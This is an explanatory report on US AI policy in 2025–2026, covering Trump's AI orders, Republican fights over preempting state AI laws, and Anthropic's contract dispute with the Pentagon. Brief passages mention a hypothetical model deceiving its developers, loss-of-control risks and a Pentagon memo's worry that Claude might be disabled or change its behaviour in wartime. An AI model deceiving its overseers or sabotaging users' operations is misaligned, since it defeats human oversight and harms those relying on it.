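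The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret on October 13, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgments.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. It has four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026), and its leader is Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026) reports that it will deal with consumers, public-interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies. Trump wrote that it would keep America in the lead and "protect the interests, and improve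 the lives, of all Americans", in a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He put dominance first in the announcement and did not mention new powers over companies.

### The two systems compared

| Function | Biden's policy, 2023 | Trump's policy, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models to cover | Published threshold of computing power | The NSA director decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities |
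| Getting information | Companies had to report their plans, security and test results | Companies may give the government access to the model |
| Testing by the government | AI Safety Institute, by agreement | CAISI, by agreement, plus the classified test |
| Stopping a release | No power to do so | None in the June order, but export controls in practice |
| Catastrophic risks named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks in the June order, with other weapons in the Action Plan |
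| Bias and civil rights | A guiding principle | No equivalent, but a ban on federal purchases of "woke AI" |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act and emergency powers | Presidential discretion and export-control law |

The new system is better designed in one respect, because it tests models for dangerous abilities. Biden's threshold relied on computing power, which Newsom had criticized in SB 1047 as a poor measure of danger. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a government test of dangerous abilities is a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order. However, a company could work out for itself whether it had exceeded Biden's threshold, which it cannot do with a classified test.

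Federal policy on loss of human control has weakened more than policy on other AI risks. In his order, Biden named loss of control as a danger and asked companies to report whether their models could copy themselves. The June 2026 order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would be exempt. The closest replacement for Biden's provisions is the research on controlling models in the Action Plan.

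### Did partisanship destroy the policy?

Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order even if AI safety had been no more partisan than the average subject. Presidents routinely revoke the other party's executive orders, and Trump revoked dozens of unrelated orders in the same document as this one. Other details could suggest that AI safety policy ended because of its association with Biden. Trump promised to repeal the order about five weeks after its signing, Wang would not say what was wrong with it, and the new administration offered nothing in its place.

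The other reading is that the order was repealed mostly in name. Testing continued at CAISI under a new title, screening of synthetic DNA returned in a stricter form, and by the summer of 2026 the government was reviewing models before release and had stopped one company from offering two of them. This reading fits the facts better for these functions, but it is wrong about the mandatory reports and the civil rights provisions, which did not come back.

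The return is also evidence that people don't judge AI safety only by which party supports it. Mythos changed the administration's mind, and Trump signed the June order within two months of its announcement. The change was easier because the danger was specific and involved hacking, Republicans already trusted the agencies that took charge of it, and nobody had to call the policy AI safety.

But partisan coding, or at least years of campaigning against regulation, seems to have affected the form the policy took. An administration that had promised never to license AI could not easily ask Congress for a licensing law, or publish rules that looked like one, so it relied on private requests and a letter to a single company. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* instead attributes the approach to Trump's preference for governing by personal discretion in every field. Both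 explanations may be true. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the outcome a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

For most of the sixteen months between the two orders, no company had a federal duty to report what its most powerful models could do, even though those models were improving quickly. The published evidence does not show that any particular danger went unnoticed as a result. The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

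## The attempt to block state AI laws and the split among Republicans

From May 2025 onward, Republican leaders and the Trump administration repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. They put a ten-year ban on state regulation in a budget bill, sought to include preemption of state laws in a defense bill, and then turned to an executive order. None of these efforts had produced a federal law by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout, but some of the most effective resistance came from their own party. The fight over preemption is therefore the best test so far of whether Republicans form one bloc on AI.

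### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main package of tax breaks and spending cuts, by one vote. One section would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It would have covered both existing and future laws, and it set no federal rules to replace them. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a law firm's alert, says it would have halted more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

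Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known about the section when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. Because the bill covered so much else, its passage is weak evidence of how many House Republicans wanted a ban on state AI laws.

Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of funding. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to receive new funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which extends internet service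 to places that lack it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new money at $500 million. A state could in principle have kept its AI laws and forgone the funds. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

Legislators from all 50 states objected, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former press secretary to Trump, led the governors.

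Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted some laws, including child safety rules and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI tools to copy a performer's voice without consent. Critics said that, despite the exemptions, states could still lose the power to enforce any AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

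Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*. That night she joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a sponsor. The Senate agreed, 99 to 1, shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1.

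### How to read the 99–1 vote

The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much Republican senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after withdrawing the compromise. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the entire budget bill, so even his vote may not have been an endorsement. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, with support from the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Their allies in the Senate probably did not all suddenly change their minds. Once the provision was certain to lose, voting for it would have gained a senator nothing and given opponents material for an attack ad.

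Few Republicans may have firmly opposed the moratorium. The party had 53 seats, so if every Democrat wanted the provision out, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Cruz's retreat suggests he expected to lose at least that many, but it doesn't show whether the other 48 Republicans who voted to remove it were firmly opposed. He claimed the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. The claim was self-serving, but Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. The budget bill itself passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so party leaders could afford to lose few, if any, votes over AI.

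The governors' letter is better evidence of a split, because the governors signed it while the outcome was still open. But they were defending their own powers, which governors of both parties usually do. Senators had not defied Trump very openly either. Cruz told them Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but a secondhand remark is a much weaker party cue than the public demand Trump made that November.

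### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a rule in one state can change an AI product in all of them, because a developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned of a patchwork of more than 1,000 AI-related laws. Most of these were still bills, but S&P Global cites a count of 145 laws enacted in 2025, over 50% more than the year before.

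There is also a democratic argument for blocking state AI laws. If companies follow the rules of the strictest large state, people in Texas live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, made this complaint about New York's RAISE Act, which they said turned the state into a "de facto national regulator". Supporters can use this argument to answer conservatives who invoke states' rights, since on this view the states most in need of protection are those that chose not to regulate.

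The administration often cites the burden of differing state AI laws on small companies. A large firm can hire lawyers to follow 50 legislatures, while a start-up may have to stay out of some states. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, quotes Trump's view that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder "particularly for start-ups".

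Trump mainly argues that AI is a matter of national security and that, while the United States is competing with China, letting states clutter the rules for such an important industry is too risky (Fortune, 2026). Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the AI industry's super PAC, asked in Weigel (2025), *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control the transition to AI. Cruz also objected that left-wing groups wanted to use regulation in Democratic states to "mandate woke AI".

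The patchwork argument is strongest for everyday uses of AI. A start-up that sells hiring software could face different duties in Colorado and Illinois, and some of those duties would fall on its customers. The argument is weaker for laws against catastrophic risk, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are very similar and mainly bind very large developers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is also unlikely to lose its lead over China because it has to publish a safety plan. Supporters of blocking state laws can reply that these laws are this mild only because two governors weakened them, and that later bills may be stricter and less alike.

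The moratorium would have removed state rules without creating federal ones, a flaw that these arguments do not address and that Steyer described as "offering nothing in return". A person who wanted a single national standard could still refuse to give up state laws before seeing it.

### The populist right's objections

Conservatives who fought preemption had several reasons, which support different policies. Greene's main reason was federalism. In November 2025 she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else for the benefit of their state". She had also warned in June that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so restricting the states could be dangerous.

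Blackburn was more concerned about the people the moratorium would leave unprotected. She said in the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, while states had acted to protect children and entertainers. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online lobbied alongside her. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

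But Blackburn is open to preemption. In March 2026 she released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws that conflict with it. Her aim is "to solve the patchwork of state laws", as quoted in a commentary by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who favors preemption (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Blackburn might vote for a federal law with strong protection for children, while Greene might still oppose it.

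Distrust of large technology companies contributes to the split. Many conservatives believe these companies censored them on social media and see little reason to give the companies more freedom. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, Sacks, represented an industry with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". The institute has also surveyed voters, and its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who favored preemption.

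Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri comes closest to combining these worries with AI safety. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on the 2023 licensing proposal, introduced a bill to require the government to evaluate advanced models before release for risks including loss of human control. That November Hawley and another Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia, proposed making companies report jobs lost to AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, used his *War Room* show, where he attacks technology billionaires as enemies of working people, to campaign against the moratorium. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

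Most Republican opponents, though, gave little attention to catastrophic risk. They and AI safety advocates both wanted to stop the moratorium, but the two groups would have to agree on much more to pass a law on frontier models.

### The defense bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws. On November 19, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language, which House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. Trump now publicly demanded preemption, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", but leaders left it out of the final bill.

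This was a harder test of loyalty than the July vote, because Republicans knew what the president wanted. But they were not solely responsible for the result. A defense bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats could have blocked it on their own.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructed federal agencies to try to block state AI laws after Congress had not done so. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the order starts a series of agency actions that might lead to lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal money. The order cannot cancel a state law itself. Several agencies had until March 11, 2026 to act, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that three of the main steps due that day had not appeared.

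| Instruction | Progress |
|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Created on January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce Department: identify "onerous" state laws | Missed the March deadline and had published nothing by June 22 |
| Commerce Department: deny leftover broadband money to states with such laws | States were still waiting for rules on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Proposed a statement on July 1, nearly four months late |
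| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national reporting standard for AI | Had to wait for the Commerce Department's list |
| White House advisers: recommend a federal law | Released a four-page framework on March 20 |

The threat to withhold money looked serious because many Republican states have large rural areas that need broadband. It applied to "non-deployment funds", the money left in the BEAD program after states have paid for their networks. But the order limits the penalty "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" (quoted in Lawfare), and lawyers doubt how far that extends. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also told senators in February that states would keep this money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Senators were still asking for guidance in the autumn (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

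In its proposal, the FTC claims that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed that law by the time the commission published the proposal. The privacy group EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law at all.

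### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jung counts the case as the task force's first victory, because the court blocked enforcement within days. But Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains, and no judge ruled on whether the law was constitutional. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a narrower law based on giving people notice. Colorado legislators had been arguing over revisions since they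 passed the original, so the lawsuit may only have led them to narrow it sooner.

The administration did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI tools for "nudification", or making sexual images of real people, by a combined legislative vote of 197 to 1. When xAI sued, the Justice Department filed a statement in August arguing that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the ban. The judge refused to suspend it, writing that the company's delay in suing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

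Neither case concerned catastrophic risk or gave the administration a precedent to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Jung, who supports preemption, concluded that lawsuits were too slow and that Congress would have to act. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a milder form of preemption. The preemption in their draft would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), less than a third as long as the original moratorium. The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. Their later FRONTIER Act also limits which state laws it would override.

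### What Republican states passed anyway

States kept passing AI laws in 2026 despite Trump's order. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. These figures do not support the claim Sanders and Schneier (2026) made in March, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that the order had "neutered" the states.

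Republican-controlled states were only slightly less likely than Democratic-controlled ones to pass AI laws. By July, 61% of states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had passed one, compared with 69% of states where Democrats held all three. Eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. States with more broadband money at stake were not clearly less likely to pass AI laws.

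The order may still have influenced which subjects legislators chose. It directed the White House advisers drafting a federal law to leave state rules on child safety and data centers in place, and states led by each party worked on both subjects in 2026. Brennen notes that these subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. The order did not exempt state rules on frontier models, and only Illinois, which Democrats control, passed a full law on those models in 2026.

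### Utah's AI safety bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act (HB 286) in Utah's 2026 session. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required frontier developers to publish safety plans, child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and it protected whistleblowers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill on conservative grounds, since it created no new agency and gave private lawyers no new right to sue.

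A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. Then, on February 12, the White House sent a memo to Utah's Republican Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Within days, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold. It never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

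In the floor debate, Fiefia had talked about a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, and blamed the company for rushing its product out and ignoring its own safety protocols. Linking frontier safety to child protection should have helped the bill, since Sacks had said the administration would not target child safety laws. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking that promise. The White House could answer that HB 286 was mainly a frontier bill with a child safety section, which fairly describes much of its text.

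Pressure from the White House is the most likely reason the bill failed. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, blamed the "mid-session attack memo". McKay had an interest in blaming Washington, but the timing fits her account. Legislators were also still willing to regulate AI. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reported that bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes were still advancing in the same session.

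The memo is also unusually good evidence of partisan coding because it contained no argument. Legislators who turned against HB 286 after reading the memo had learned only who opposed the bill. They may have acted out of loyalty to Trump, or out of fear that Utah would lose broadband money or face a lawsuit. The second motive is closer to ordinary bargaining between governments than to partisan coding. The bill may also never have had a majority in the full House, since a committee vote is only a rough guide to how the full House would vote.

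### DeSantis and the Florida House

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its main provisions, according to Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026), would require minors to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots, require bots to remind users that they are not human, and prohibit the use of a person's name or likeness without consent. DeSantis said that technology companies had put profit ahead of safety, and that without good laws AI could bring "an age of darkness and deceit".

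The Florida Senate passed the bill with support from both parties, but the House, which Republicans also controlled, would not take it up. DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session that began on April 28, mainly to redraw congressional districts. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the bill again and the House again refused to take it up.

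The House speaker, Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, said consistently that AI was a matter for the federal government. In February, ClickOrlando's *Artificial intelligence bill of rights frozen in Florida House as Senate version* (2026) quoted him as having "massive concerns" about a state's ability to deal with technology. By April he was citing Trump's executive order, and News From The States relayed a report that the administration had contacted him about the bill. He seems to have been following a cue from his party. But he also told reporters that if Congress did nothing, "the state's got to do what we have to do", according to the Miami Herald.

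Perez had other reasons to refuse. He and DeSantis had been feuding, and FOX 13 News' *Florida AI legislation update* reports that Perez vowed the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for the governor. According to WLRN (2026), the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas. In the special session it also rejected the governor's vaccine bill, which had nothing to do with Trump's AI order. DeSantis had been losing influence since Trump beat him in the 2024 presidential primaries, so defying him carried less political risk than it once had.

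Perez also cited procedure, saying that nobody had filed bills on these subjects before the special session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). The bill's House sponsor, Alex Rizo, had earlier said that Perez thought it needed more work (WPTV, *Florida AI Bill of Rights appears unlikely to pass this year*). Some opponents disliked the bill's contents, including a technology trade association that said it would impose heavy compliance costs without targeting specific harms (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, *Profile in Courage*). DeSantis accused the House of giving in to large technology companies.

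Trump's order probably mattered less in Florida than the memo did in Utah. It gave Perez a respectable reason to reject the governor's bill, since he could cite the leader of his own party. But even without the order, he would still have had his feud with the governor and his doubts about state regulation, and the bill might well have died anyway.

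## Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

While the White House was pressing Republican states to drop their AI bills, it was also fighting Anthropic, the AI company that had most openly supported such laws. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Within five months, Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and the Pentagon had declared it a risk to national security.

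### Sacks's charge

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had posted an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

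Critics could point to Anthropic's policy positions, hiring and investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the company had endorsed California's SB 53 a month before Sacks's post. It had hired people from the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official who became its head of national security. Its early investors included the effective altruists Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. In September, Crouse (2025) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* that the company stood out from its competitors for keeping its distance from Trump.

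These claims are mostly accurate, but they don't show that Anthropic was trying to shut out start-ups. SB 53's strictest rules apply only to the largest developers, and Anthropic had earlier helped weaken SB 1047 and opposed licensing. Most of the state bills that Sacks complained about did not concern frontier models.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that a law requiring safety frameworks would favor Anthropic. The company already published one, so the law would cost it little and might cost a less careful rival more. The advantage was probably small, because OpenAI and Google published frameworks too. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) read Sacks as claiming that talk of AI safety was just one company's commercial tactic, and called this a "convenient line for the accelerationists". Researchers with no stake in Anthropic,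 such as Yoshua Bengio, gave warnings similar to the company's.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. That older complaint about chatbots' opinions, though unrelated to SB 53, gave conservatives who cared little about start-ups a reason to distrust the company's views on safety. Ted Cruz had similarly linked AI safety to censorship in 2024.

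### Anthropic's reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, said he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance on the need for applications that help people, such as medical breakthroughs. He denied that Claude, the company's AI model, was politically biased. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quoted him as saying that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

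Anthropic and the administration did share some common ground. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic had welcomed Trump's plans for faster permits for data centers and power, more federal use of AI, and stronger safety testing. It also wanted strict export controls and a standard for transparency in AI development. Export controls are mainly a way to keep advanced chips from China, which many Republicans also want to do. In December 2025, Chhabra testified on export controls before a Senate subcommittee led by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Two days later, Amodei met Trump officials and senators from both parties, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

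Some of Anthropic's defenders may have made its problem with Republicans worse. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes support from Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major donor to Democrats.

### The contract dispute

Anthropic was already a military supplier. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose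 a target and fire without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans very much.

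On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory, because the designation is for suppliers the military cannot safely use and the act is for suppliers it needs. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

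The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic should not decide what the military may do. The law already limits this, and Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The objection is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask a supplier what its contract permits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed something close to this in December, when they said officials could call the company in real time to request an exception.

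Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to end a contract, but it does not explain why the government went much further.

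### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

In the dispute over surveillance and weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". Three days earlier he had called the same concerns understandable, which suggests that he used the label more to shape how the public saw Anthropic than to address its contract terms.

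On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

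### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on March 9, because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Request to suspend the measures | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
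| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The wording of the laws partly explains the different results. Lin read § 3252 as a defense against hostile actors, and cited a 2012 Pentagon instruction that mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Section 4713 is broader and covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that government users had already run into such refusals. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's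 words pointed to different threats.

The courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas found that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without any retaliation from the Pentagon. The talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause.

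Lin pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years without worrying anyone. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public, and then cited the company's press statements as a reason for distrust. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Katsas's account explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. Lin's account better explains the wider ban, since a disagreement over military contract terms is no reason for the Treasury to stop using Claude or for a defense contractor to remove it from unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

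The judges' votes mostly followed party lines. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the Pentagon's action.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Reuters reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work.

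### Who took sides

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs from outsiders supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. It lists one for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama.

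Several supporters came from the right. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation backed Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation filed a brief with Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, and Saif Khan, Biden's former technology adviser. These groups were mostly defending free speech and limits on government power, so their support is weak evidence of their views on AI safety. It shows, however, that Trump's label did not persuade everyone on the right.

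Administration officials and some conservative media treated the case as a fight with a political opponent. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April ruling a "resounding victory", and Fox News ran a headline about Anthropic's "Democratic ties". The company's spending in the midterms later gave critics more to cite.

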